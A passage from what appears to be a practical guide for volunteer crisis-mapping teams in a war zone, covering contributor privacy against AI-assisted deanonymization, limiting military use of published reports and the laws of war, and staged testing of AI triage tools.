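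Photo files often contain metadata, such as the time, the type of phone and sometimes exact coordinates, that could help identify the contributor. But verifiers want the original file for its quality and its metadata. One solution is for a single verifier to open the original on a separate computer and record only what the team needs, such as "file time fits the claimed strike". Everyone else works from a copy without metadata. The team should store separate hashes for the original and the copy.

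Metadata can be edited, so it's useful evidence but not proof. A colleague who never sees the metadata has to trust the first verifier's note, which makes mistakes harder to catch. A second verifier can check the original when a report might lead to an urgent alert.

The database brings all this information together, so a single break-in could expose hundreds of people. OCHA's *Towards enhanced data responsibility in humanitarian action* describes a 2021 hack that affected the US aid agency USAID, Catholic Relief Services and more than 150 other organisations, and says that many humanitarian organisations struggle to detect attacks. A small volunteer team is unlikely to do better, so it should limit what an intruder could find as well as try to keep intruders out.

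### What AI adds

AI makes it easier to identify people from details that would once have taken an investigator hours to piece together. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a short example in which the writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions a crowded mall before the evening prayer, and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games opening ceremony after school. The text includes no name or city, but a model can infer that the writer probably lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33.

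Removing names may not be enough to protect contributors. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked AI models to name the person behind each one. The five best set-ups identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of interviews whose subjects could be identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of this sample.

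The people in the study had all introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages, so the success rate would probably be much lower for a shopkeeper who rarely goes online. But a government can also search other records, including its register of phone owners. Safeguards in a commercial AI service might not stop it, because two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download and run.

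AI can also link reports by the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to match people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others. When set so that 90 percent of its matches were correct, the system matched 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

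Reports to a crisis map are usually much shorter than a Reddit history, but they contain places and times. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that four points, each combining a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a mobile phone dataset. A contributor who sends four reports from near home might reveal as much.

A team that uses pseudonymous codes can make such linking harder by giving each contributor a new code after about ten reports and carrying over only the totals, such as "eight confirmed, one false, one unsettled". The team then deletes the record connecting the old and new codes. However, if a contributor later turns out to be an impostor, the team cannot find and recheck the reports they sent under earlier codes.

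Summaries can also expose identifying details to the public. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then had software group the conversations and summarise each group. When the summaries quoted examples, planted details appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. None appeared after Mehta removed recognisable identifiers and published summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations, but this also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

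A mapping team could not use the same minimum, because a true warning from a village may be based on one report. It can instead ban quotations in public summaries, but a summary can still reveal a person through a description such as "a nurse who lives opposite the police station". Mehta warns that automatic removal misses such descriptions.

AI systems can also miss names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that ambiguous names could leak into an AI system's summaries even when the system was supposed to protect privacy. This may be a particular problem in Persian, which has no capital letters and in which names such as Omid ("hope") and Baran ("rain") are also ordinary words.

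### Outside services and the team's own machines

If the team uses an outside AI service, the provider receives a copy of each report. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that prompts, uploaded files and conversation logs can expose people even if the provider never trains a model on them. The copies may also reach other companies. For example, the *Alma Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers a chatbot from the aid organisation IRC, allows approved outside contractors and vendors to see the chatbot's logs.

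In the Sudan survey by Ali and colleagues, about half of the volunteers worried about exposing sensitive information. One interviewee kept lists of aid recipients out of AI tools but put them in online storage. Storage companies hold copies too, so a team should ask both AI and storage companies what they keep, for how long, and who can see it. These questions still matter if the team has turned off the use of its data for training. Ali and colleagues recommend that AI companies offer an option to retain no data where feasible.

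A model on the team's own computer avoids sending reports to an AI company, but the team then has to secure and maintain the computer:

| | Outside service | Model on the team's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The team, the AI company and possibly its contractors | The team |
| Main danger | Stored logs, a leak at the company or a legal demand for data | Theft, hacking or a badly configured computer |
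| Quality | Access to the strongest models | Depends on the model and the hardware |
| Sudden bursts of reports | Usually easy to handle | May create a queue |
| Upkeep | Mostly the company's job | The team's job |

A rented server falls somewhere in between, because the hosting company controls the machine. Local software may also keep logs, so the team has to turn off logging or delete the logs.

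A local model may be fast enough. At two minutes per report, it would process the hypothetical team's 140 daily reports in less than five hours. A night with 300 extra reports would add ten hours. On such a night, the team could have the model process the shortest messages first and have volunteers read the rest themselves.

The quality of local models varies with the task and language, as the earlier results for GPT-oss-120b and NLLB-200 show. The team should therefore test a local model on its own old reports before deciding it needs an outside service.

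A sensible compromise is to process original reports locally and send only edited text to an outside service, and only when the local model does the task poorly. Reports from very small places should stay local even after editing. If the local model misses 10 percent of urgent reports and the outside one misses 5 percent, keeping these reports local means that more of the urgent ones go unread. Volunteers can reduce the harm by reading all the reports from small places themselves, if there are few enough.

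### How much a rounded location hides

Coarsening means publishing a less exact location, usually by rounding its coordinates. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.11 kilometres. The same step in longitude gets shorter further from the equator, and at Tehran's latitude of about 35.7 degrees it is:

1.11 km × cos(35.7°) = about 0.90 km

Coordinates rounded to two decimals therefore cover an area of 1.11 × 0.90, or about one square kilometre. The number of people in that area depends on where it is. The table assumes 10,000 people per square kilometre in the city and 50 in a rural district:

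| Decimals kept | Area | People in the city | People in the rural district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 100 square metres | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 | About 0.01 square kilometres | 100 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | About 1 square kilometre | 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 | About 100 square kilometres | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

Rounding coordinates to two decimals hides a city contributor among 10,000 people, but a rural one among only 50. Hiding the rural contributor among 10,000 people would require an area of 200 square kilometres, or a square about 14 kilometres wide. Choosing the area by population is therefore better than rounding every location to the same number of decimals.

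Rounding works better than moving each point a random distance. If the team adds a new random shift to every report from the same flat, the average of the points gets closer to the flat as reports accumulate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so 25 reports reduce a 500-metre error to about 100 metres. Rounding puts every report from the flat in the same square. The map should show the whole square, because a pin in the middle could lead the police to someone who had nothing to do with the report.

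All these figures assume that the location is the only clue. Suppose a video shows smoke from high up, looking north. If one in five of the 10,000 people lives high enough and a quarter of those have a window facing north, only 500 remain. A water tank in the foreground might narrow this to one building, and the angle of its roof might narrow it to one window. AI can also speed up this search. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes how a model can pick out visual clues and use them to narrow the location step by step. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested models with the metadata removed, so they had to rely on clues such as road markings, signs and vegetation.

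Blurring the foreground or cropping the video helps, but the remaining view may still reveal where the camera was. If someone could identify the window the contributor filmed from, the safest choice is not to publish the footage.

The team also has to distinguish the contributor's location from that of the danger. Showing a checkpoint as a one-kilometre square does little to help someone choose a road. The map can name the junction if hundreds of people pass it each day, because any of them could have reported it. It should still leave out the footage and the time the report arrived. If only three houses overlook the road, the team may have to wait until more people have seen the checkpoint, or warn about the wider area.

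The wording of an alert can identify someone too. The sample caution about soldiers threatening to shell a village attributed the threat to "one resident". In a village of 50 people, the soldiers may remember who heard them, so "according to an unconfirmed report" would be safer. If they threatened only one family, even that wording might not protect the sender. The team would then have to weigh the danger to the sender against the danger to the village, and ask the sender what they want if it can do so safely.

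### From intake to deletion

A team can borrow much of its procedure from existing standards. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* set a minimum standard for OCHA and put into practice IASC's *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), a common framework for aid organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) data protection handbook and the Berkeley Protocol, a UN-backed guide to open-source investigations, both tell organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. However, the Protocol also asks investigators to preserve evidence so that a court can rely on it, which may mean keeping originals that a cautious mapping team would rather delete.

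The first step is to collect less information. The form should ask what happened, where and when, but should not ask for the sender's name, job or address. The team should tell people not to take risks to film, and never ask someone at home to go back to the window for a clearer shot. As a result, some reports will stay marked "could not confirm".

Next, the team removes identifiers before any model processes the report. Ordinary software can drop the account name, phone number, profile photo and file metadata. A volunteer then edits the text, because details other than names can identify someone. Suppose someone writes, "I live above the bakery in Karimabad. Soldiers stopped my daughter Sahar at the main junction at seven." Without Sahar's name, the message still reveals where the family lives and that soldiers stopped the daughter. For sorting, the model needs only "checkpoint at the main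 junction in Karimabad, seen at about 07:00".

Editing 140 reports at one minute each takes 140 minutes, or about 8 percent of the team's 1,800 available minutes. A local model can save some of this time by suggesting cuts, but it has to read the original reports, so the team has to treat the computer it runs on as part of the protected database. The volunteer must also keep details needed to assess the danger or the evidence. For example, removing "my neighbour told me" would make a rumour look like a first-hand account.

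*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* recommends testing edited text by trying to identify people from it, rather than by counting the names removed. A trusted person who knows the area can try this on 100 edited reports without seeing the originals. Even if they identify nobody, people could still be identifiable from about 3 percent of edited reports, or four of the 140 that arrive each day.

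The third step is to keep the key that links codes to accounts in a separate encrypted store, with its own password. Verifiers see only the codes, so someone who steals a verifier's password gets the reports but not the accounts behind them, although the text could still identify some people. A verifier who has a question sends it to one of two people who hold the key, and that person passes it on to the contributor. This may add hours when neither is available.

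The team then deletes each kind of data on a schedule. The periods below are starting points, and the team should shorten them if the danger to contributors increases:

| Data | When to delete or change it |
|---|---|
| Text and logs held by an AI tool | As soon as the model has answered, if the tool allows it |
| Link between code and account | When the contributor asks, or after 30 days without a report |
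| Chat with the contributor | 7 days after the report closes |
| Exact arrival time | Round to the day when the report closes |
| Original file and its metadata | 30 days after the report closes |
| Edited report, label and history of changes | Keep while useful, but check again for identifying details |

Backups need a deletion schedule too, because if the team keeps each backup for 30 days, a chat deleted on day 7 could survive until day 37. The team cannot delete the mobile operator's records, which last at least six months, or copies that other people have saved.

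Deletion makes some later checks impossible. Volunteers can repeat a verification from the original material only within 30 days, and if new evidence arrives after three months, they may no longer be able to ask the sender about it. The team can record how often it needs something it has deleted, without recording whose it was. If this happens with one report in 200, the deletion schedule hinders verification little, but if it happens with one in ten, the team might keep original files longer and still delete the contact details.

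The team should decide separately what to do with possible evidence of a serious crime. If the contributor agrees, the team can transfer the original to an organisation equipped to preserve evidence, then delete its own copy. The contributor should know that the file could leak from the receiving organisation. If nobody can reach the contributor safely, the team should not treat their silence as consent.

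As a last step before publishing, someone who knows the area and did not verify the report spends up to 15 minutes trying to identify the sender from the proposed entry and any footage. They look for faces, voices, reflections and distinctive wording, and ask how many people could have seen the event from the sender's position. If they can narrow the sender's location to a few homes, the team removes details and the same person tries again.

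If a team withholds both the footage and the name of the town, the public has to take its word for what happened. The team can let a second trusted organisation inspect the evidence and, if they agree, say so on the map. This gives readers some independent assurance, but it also lets another organisation see footage that could reveal where the contributor lives.

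## Limiting military use of the map and legal danger to contributors

An army can use what contributors report even if their identities are protected. A checkpoint entry that helps a driver choose another road can also help an attacker find soldiers. A confirmed strike on the map can help residents avoid unexploded bombs, but it can also help the force that fired learn whether it hit its target. Because anyone can open a public map, a team can limit military use only by choosing what to publish and what to share privately. These choices also affect contributors, because civilians who send military information can lose their legal protection from attack, and their own government may treat them as spies.

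### What the Libya maps contained

In late April 2011, during an internet blackout in Tripoli, the operators of the website The Voices Feeds phoned a source in the city. They posted on Twitter that an eyewitness had seen 200 to 250 cars with mounted guns waiting at a tobacco factory. Another Twitter user added this report to a map of Tripoli, which was published on 14 May with a hashtag that made it easy to find. *Crisis Mapping Intelligence Information During the Libyan Civil War* (Stottlemyre and Stottlemyre, 2012) traces this chain and examines whether such volunteers had produced tactical intelligence, meaning information that forces can use in a particular operation.

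One study of Twitter users who often used the hashtags #NATO and #Libya compared their behaviour with the six steps that US military doctrine sets out for producing intelligence: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. The users requested particular facts, collected and filtered the answers, combined them on maps, published the maps and asked for clarifications. The study concluded that they had replicated every step, knowingly or not, and that some of the results met the minimum requirements for tactical intelligence.

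The UN's Libya Crisis Map began with humanitarian information, but tactical details appeared as a no-fly zone became imminent, according to Steve Stottlemyre in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Did Libyan crisis mapping create usable military intelligence?* (2013). The public version hid the text of reports to protect people, but a report's title and location are enough to reveal a group of gun trucks.

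It is much less clear whether any of this affected the fighting. Stottlemyre found no public information about how much commanders used the maps. A NATO official said that the alliance combined information from every source it could, including Twitter, so its analysts may well have seen some of this material, but that does not show that NATO bombed anything because of it. The tobacco factory report was at least two weeks old when the map came out, so the cars could have left by then. People who put #NATO in their posts were more likely than most volunteers to want NATO to read them, so the study cannot show how common this was among crisis mappers.

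NATO also approached people directly. The Atlantic Council's *NATO and the Information War in Libya* describes a call to Nagi Idris, a research scientist in Leeds who had been gathering information about medical needs in Libya. Idris was frightened, and he and his wife asked the British government whether the caller was genuine. Half an hour later, an official confirmed the caller's name and said that the UK was happy for them to cooperate. A mapping team could receive a similar call, so it should agree beforehand on how to answer.

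### Apps built to help an army

Volunteers in Libya improvised, but Ukraine's government has since built tools for the purpose. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) describes them in detail. People use eVorog ("e-Enemy"), the chatbot that requires a Diia login, to send photos, videos and locations of Russian forces. After each submission, they receive a message that every shot "means one less enemy". Ukrainians had used eVorog more than 628,000 times by late 2024.

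ePPO is for air defence. A user chooses "drone" or "missile" from a menu, points the phone at the object and presses a button. The phone's location and compass reading appear on air defence maps within two to seven seconds. On 22 October 2022, Ukrainian forces shot down a cruise missile with the app's help for the first time.

These tools help Ukraine defend itself but put their users at serious risk. Ukrainian military intelligence has asked residents of occupied areas to report Russian air defence systems through eVorog, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence urges residents in TOT to report Russian air defense systems*. In the village of Motyzhyn, Russian troops executed a man after finding pictures of their tanks on his phone. Hathaway and colleagues found no official announcement warning users that they might lose their legal protection from attack, although a minister told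 people in Crimea to delete their messages and photos after sending them.

### When a report counts as taking part in the fighting

Under the laws of war, armed forces must not attack civilians except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but HCSS's *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023) notes that the rule is widely held to bind all states as customary law.

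The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out three criteria for direct participation in 2009, and an act has to meet all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to hurt a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- Direct causation: the act leads directly to that harm, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
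- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one side and against another.

The criteria are influential but not binding. The ICRC had wanted a text that all its experts could support, but gave up on that goal when they disagreed.

The military lawyers Schmitt and Biggerstaff conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022) that an ePPO report meets all three criteria. Schmitt concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022) that a warning from Syria's Sentry does not. The warning could also help soldiers take cover, so it meets the first two criteria, but it does not meet the third because its purpose is to protect civilians. The table adds two cases closer to a crisis map. The entry for the strike video follows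 the reasoning of Hathaway and colleagues about investigations of past events, and the entry for the checkpoint applies the same three criteria cautiously.

| Report | Likely to affect military operations? | Directly? | Meant to help one side fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sighting sent through ePPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft sighting sent to Sentry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video of last month's strike sent to an archive | Unlikely | No | No |
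| Checkpoint sent to a map for civilians | Possibly | Usually not | No |

Purpose here means what the act is for, regardless of what the sender privately hopes. In Schmitt's view, someone who uses a civilian warning app to alert soldiers is taking part in the fighting, just as a baseball bat becomes a weapon when used to attack a soldier. A mapping team that sent checkpoint reports straight to an army could therefore change the last row of the table.

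If the team secretly supplied the army with information, contributors with no reason to suspect it would probably keep their legal protection. Schmitt makes this argument about Premise, a company that paid people to take photos and complete surveys, and also worked for the US and other governments. But a soldier who found the app on someone's phone couldn't tell whether its owner knew about the army's involvement. Telling contributors would be more honest, but those who continued could then lose their protection. The team can avoid both problems by not supplying the army.

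Other writers disagree about whether using a reporting app amounts to direct participation. DeGroote, in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, argues that it does only in exceptional circumstances. An article from SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, states flatly that civilians who report enemy movements are direct participants. Hathaway and colleagues reach the same conclusion about users of both Ukrainian apps. The case for direct participation is strongest for ePPO, because its data can guide a shot within seconds. An eVorog photo may instead become evidence for a prosecutor or contribute to an attack days later.

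Lawyers also dispute how long the loss of protection lasts. On the ICRC's narrow view, it lasts roughly from opening the app to finishing the report, so someone who spends one minute a week reporting would be a lawful target for about 52 minutes a year. On the broad view in the US Defense Department's manual, a person with a pattern of reporting can remain a lawful target between reports until they permanently stop. Schmitt and Biggerstaff favour the broad view because they consider the narrow one unworkable for soldiers. Hathaway and colleagues object that nobody has defined how many reports make a pattern, or how a civilian could show the enemy that they had stopped.

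Neighbours are at risk too, because an army weighing the expected civilian harm of an attack on a nearby military target does not have to count people who are directly participating in hostilities. Excluding them may make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

Schmitt notes that the 1977 protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of the person's status. This rule does not always protect civilians who are suspected of reporting troop positions. In the first war crimes trial in Ukraine, a Russian soldier was convicted of shooting a civilian he suspected of reporting his position by phone.

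### Spying laws

Schmitt and Biggerstaff point out that direct participation in hostilities does not itself break international law, but a country's own law may make it a crime. Civilians who take part also lack the immunity that protects captured soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. A government can also punish people who never took part in the fighting.

Iran's government has accused people who volunteer information to Mahsa Alert of spying for Israel or gathering intelligence for the US military, according to Fox Business. Fox Business reported no evidence for the accusation. However, the map is public, so the team could never prove that Israeli and American analysts had not used it.

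On 30 November 2026, human rights groups said Iran's Supreme Court had upheld a video blogger's death sentence, according to Iran International's *Iranian blogger faces execution over alleged photo of missile strike* (2026). The authorities accused her of sending a photo of a strike site to a Persian-language news outlet abroad. Even if she did, sending journalists a photo of a past strike would probably not count as direct participation on either view. RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'* reports that the authorities say they have charged increasing numbers of people with espionage for "cooperation with the enemy".

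Volunteers abroad may also be in danger. The National's *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (2026) describes a campaign encouraging government supporters to send information about dissidents through an online portal or messaging app. A team should let its volunteers work under pseudonyms, especially those with relatives in Iran.

Leaving military details off the map may therefore help contributors under the laws of war, but it offers them little protection in an Iranian court, where keeping their identities secret matters far more.

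### What AI changes

In 2011, the difficulty for an organisation like NATO was turning a huge amount of unstructured text into something usable. Stottlemyre and Stottlemyre argued that volunteers had done much of this work by hand. An LLM can now do it in minutes, and can combine remarks that nobody meant as military information. Suppose three people write:

- "The school has been closed since Tuesday and there are lights on all night."
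- "My bus couldn't get past the depot because of the army trucks."
- "Navigation stopped working on our side of the depot on Tuesday."

Reports that are ordinary complaints on their own can together suggest, for example, that a unit with jamming equipment arrived on Tuesday and is sleeping in the school. An intelligence service can add such clues to its other sources. Hathaway and colleagues cite a report that Palantir's software uses AI to analyse satellite images, drone footage, open-source data and reports from the ground, and then presents commanders with options.

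Most entries on the resulting list could be wrong. If only 60 of 3,000 reports reveal a real military position, a model with the same error rates as the classifier in the alert example would produce 54 correct entries and 147 false ones. Some of the false entries could be homes or student housing, as with the tip about the dormitory.

A team's triage system can accidentally create a list of troop sightings. Once a model has filled in each report's event type, place and time, anyone with access can filter for "troops" and download the result. The form should therefore have no fields for the number of soldiers, their unit, their weapons or their direction of travel. Software can also remove these details from the edited text that most verifiers see. This makes some reports harder to check, because a vehicle type may help match two videos, so one verifier may need to consult the original.

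### The case for showing military positions

Soldiers and weapons are also what civilians most need to avoid. Context, a news site, interviewed a student in Iran who relied on Gershad, an app on which users share the positions of the morality police in real time. Gershad would be useless if it hid the patrols or showed them a day late. Mahsa Alert's users likewise look for possible targets near their relatives' homes, and a map without military sites could not help them.

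The US and Israel have satellites, drones and spies, and probably know about most permanent bases already. Publishing the location of a base that has stood in the same place for years would therefore probably do little harm, and it might save the people next door. The case for publishing is much weaker for a launcher that arrived an hour ago, because an attacker might first learn of it from the map. The people living beside the launcher can often see it for themselves, so they may gain little from the entry, yet they are the most likely to die if the entry attracts a missile.

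Delay helps only when information loses its military value faster than its value to civilians. The next table uses the half-life method from the ranking rule, with invented half-lives, to show how much value remains after 24 hours:

| Information | Military half-life | Civilian half-life | Military value left | Civilian value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6% | 6% |
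| Strike site | 6 hours | 72 hours | 6% | 79% |
| Permanent base | 30 days | 30 days | 98% | 98% |

Delaying publication by a day works well for the strike site. The attacker wants to know quickly whether to fire again, but a day-old report can still warn civilians about unexploded bombs, which may remain for weeks. The same delay makes the checkpoint entry useless to everyone and makes almost no difference to the entry for the base.

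Publishing an area instead of a point has limits too. A square kilometre is too large a target for one missile, but a drone may be able to search it quickly. A force without drones or good satellite images would find the area much less useful.

### Rules a team can adopt

A single rule for all military information would either hide too much or reveal too much. A team could start with these:

| Information | What to publish | What to leave out |
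|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The junction, for up to 24 hours | Numbers, weapons and vehicles |
| Troops on the move | No entry, but a caution to avoid the road if people are in immediate danger | Position, size and direction |
| Launcher or air defence system | No entry, but a caution for a wide area if the evidence is good enough | The site and type of weapon |
| Permanent base that is already widely known | The area to avoid | New details, such as which gates are in use |
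| Strike site | The general area at once and the exact site after a day, or sooner if unexploded bombs block a street | Whether the strike destroyed its target |

If the team warns people away from one road at midnight, an analyst may guess why. The team can make this harder by using the same wording for every kind of danger, such as "avoid this road until 06:00", but people may be less willing to follow a warning without a reason. Old entries also reveal routines, such as a checkpoint that appears at the same junction every Thursday, so the team should remove expired entries from the public map and its downloads.

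The team should refuse private requests from armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors for raw reports, early access or a list of sites. It can publish this policy and count the requests it receives. A court may still order the team to hand over data, but deleting originals on schedule limits how much it has to hand over.

Military requests are hardest to refuse when an answer might save civilians, as when an officer asks whether a building is a military site or a dormitory. If it is a dormitory, the team can mark it on the public map, where every side can see it. This avoids opening a private channel that the officer could later use to ask for targets, but a force that wants to hurt students could use the same entry to find them.

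Contributors need to know these rules before they send anything. A notice on the form might read: "This map is for civilians. Please do not send details of soldiers or weapons unless people need that information to stay safe. The authorities may treat any report as spying, even if it contains no military information." Some people will decide not to report after reading this, so the map will miss some dangers.

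## Trying the system out and deciding whether to keep it

Testing translation, grouping and ranking separately doesn't show how they will work together on a busy night. A team can find out in four stages, each giving the AI more influence over live reports. It should move to the next stage only when the AI does at least as well as the team's volunteers did in the baseline.

| Stage | Who sees the AI's output | What the team measures |
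|---|---|---|
| Old reports with known outcomes | Testers | Missed dangers, wrong flags, personal details in the output |
| Silent trial on live reports | Testers, after the shift | The same, plus speed and the number of flags a day |
| Suggestions for some verifiers | Verifiers, for half of the reports | Time to first look at urgent reports, time per report, wrong decisions |
| Limited use | All verifiers, for one task | Missed events, false alerts and leaked details |

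At every stage, the team should also split the results by language and region, because a good average can hide a group whose warnings the system misses.

### Old reports

The team can use the baseline sample, whose answers are already settled, for the first test. It writes the AI's instructions using the older half of the sample and scores the AI on the newer half. If it used the same reports for both, the AI might score well only because the instructions were fitted to those reports. For an LLM, the test events should also be more recent than the model's training data, which may include accounts of how a well-known strike turned out.

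The team should run each report through the system several times to check that the results are consistent. In the study by Marston and colleagues, the reliable models gave each interview the same code in all seven runs, but Mistral Large 3 gave a third of the interviews two or three different codes. To test whether the system leaks personal details, the team can plant invented ones in the reports, as Mehta did.

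### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the AI processes live reports but its output affects nothing. Hospitals commonly use this method. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) says it can also test data security, risk thresholds and how the tool fits into daily work there. There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation between trials, some of which used measures that were useless to doctors. The researchers also warn that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another.

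A silent trial can reveal a workload problem that old reports would not. Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing AI for Good*, describe the launch of the Dataminr classifier that picks out news of violence for Insecurity Insight. They ran it beside the old system for two weeks and had people label 1,000 of its live articles. Staff had been reviewing about 46 English articles a week. The researchers estimated what each possible threshold would mean:

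| Threshold | Recall | Precision | English articles to review each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 85% | 79% | 951 |
| 0.646 | 79% | 80% | 803 |
| 0.943 | 53% | 85% | 484 |
| 0.951 (chosen) | 41% | 90% | 367 |

The original plan was to find at least 85 percent of relevant articles, but that would have meant reading 951 articles a week, which was more than the staff could manage. They accepted a threshold that would miss about six in ten relevant articles. That may be tolerable for a record of incidents, since several outlets often cover the same attack. It would be much harder to justify for warnings that only one person has sent.

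To measure recall, the team needs to read a random sample of the reports that the AI did not flag. Suppose the AI processes 4,200 reports in a month and flags 600, of which 300 describe an avoidable danger. Precision is 50 percent, but the team can't estimate recall until someone reads some of the other 3,600. If volunteers read a random 300 of these and find 6 that describe an avoidable danger, the AI probably missed about 72 in all, so its recall is 300 out of 372, or 81 percent. Because this estimate rests on only 6 missed reports, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 66 and 92 percent. At three minutes per report, reading the sample takes 15 hours.

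A completely silent trial creates a moral problem if the AI flags a real warning that no volunteer has opened. A tester could check the most severe flags after each shift and warn of any danger that people can still avoid. The team should record these cases and still count them as missed by the volunteers.

### When the fighting moves

Old test results can become misleading when the fighting moves, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software finds 90 percent of avoidable dangers reported from the capital, but only 50 percent of those reported from a border province where people write in another language. If nine in ten of these dangers are in the capital, it finds 86 percent overall (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If the fighting moves and six in ten are in the border province, it finds 66 percent (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5). A team with separate figures for each region can redo this calculation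 the same day. The team will need newly labelled reports if the fighting brings a new weapon or new slang.

The regions have to be small enough to be useful. Mahanta and Johnson describe how Data Friendly Space's system treated Gaza and the West Bank as one region, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Staff had to reconfigure it to use governorates, which are smaller administrative areas.

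Insecurity Insight's classifier also became less precise in all three languages in the last of the four months that Abilov and colleagues analysed. Its food security results dropped much sooner. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.679 on old English articles but 0.014 in live use. The researchers traced this to labels that staff had left out because their guidance was unclear. A team should therefore recheck its human labels before concluding that the model is at fault.

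The model can change too. Ticona and Anastasopoulos point out that companies update online models without notice, whereas a downloaded model stays fixed. Marston and colleagues ran all their tests within three days to limit this problem. A mapping team can run the same 50 old reports through the model every week and investigate any change in the answers.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the team checks 300 of the AI's decisions and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time follows in two lines:

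(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The second line follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 cases with no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. For a team that receives 140 reports a day, that would mean about ten serious errors a week.

| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could still be about |
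|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule also applies to the silent trial. If the random sample of 300 unflagged reports had contained no dangers, up to 1 percent of the 3,600 could still describe one. The system could then have missed as many as 36 dangers, and recall could be as low as 89 percent.

The cases have to be independent. If the 300 reports concern only 20 strikes, the team has closer to 20 cases, and the rate could be as high as 15 percent. Urgent alerts are rarer still. A team that sends two a week needs ten weeks to reach 20, so it cannot use a clean record to justify letting the AI send alerts on its own.

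### Suggestions for some verifiers, then limited use

In the third stage, software randomly selects half of the reports to come with AI suggestions, such as a category or a possible location. If verifiers chose for themselves, they might use the AI mostly on easy reports, which would make it look faster than it is. Reports of the same event should go into the same half, so that a suggestion for one does not help verifiers with another that has no suggestions.

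*Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), a computer security study, tested an AI tool that marks signs of hacking in written reports. Junior analysts who saw the tool's labels and reasons were more accurate, and time per report fell by 43 percent. This is somewhat encouraging, but an analyst can compare such a label with the text in front of them, while a verifier may have no quick way to check where someone filmed a video.

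The team needs enough reports to tell an improvement from luck. For a good chance of detecting a drop in sorting errors from 20 to 10 percent, it needs about 200 in each half. It can also include a few old reports with deliberately wrong suggestions, to see whether automation bias leads verifiers to accept them.

To test the ranking, the team can randomly divide incoming reports between two queues with equal staff, one in the AI's order and one in the usual order, and then compare how long urgent reports wait for a first look. The team should check the slowest tenth as well as the median, because a system could halve the median wait while leaving a few urgent reports unread for days. It should also count the reports nobody has opened yet, which would otherwise be left out of the average.

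The team begins limited use with one task in the language where the AI did best, for example grouping duplicate reports in Persian. People still make every decision to publish. Errors can now affect the public, so the team counts missed events and false alerts and compares these counts with those from before the trial.

### Summaries that look complete

A team may also want AI to summarise the day's reports. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) shows why this needs a separate test. It compared 121 situation reports from aid organisations with 261 written by LLMs. A situation report is a dated account of needs, damage and aid that helps agencies coordinate. The study covered a cyclone, two hurricanes, an earthquake and a flood, but no war.

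Kumar used 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, to draw up a list of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and funding. Two DeepSeek models wrote the LLM reports, each based on up to 400 English-language tweets from a single day. Other LLMs scored each kind of information as present (1 point), partly present (0.5) or absent (0), and the average was the report's completeness score.

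For Idai, the best LLM set-up scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. With another LLM as judge, the professionals led by 0.845 to 0.819. By this measure, the two were about equally complete. The numbers inside the reports gave a very different result:

| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day official figures that also appeared in the LLM reports | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
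| The same, for deaths, injuries and missing people only | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Figures in the LLM reports that appeared in that day's tweets | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

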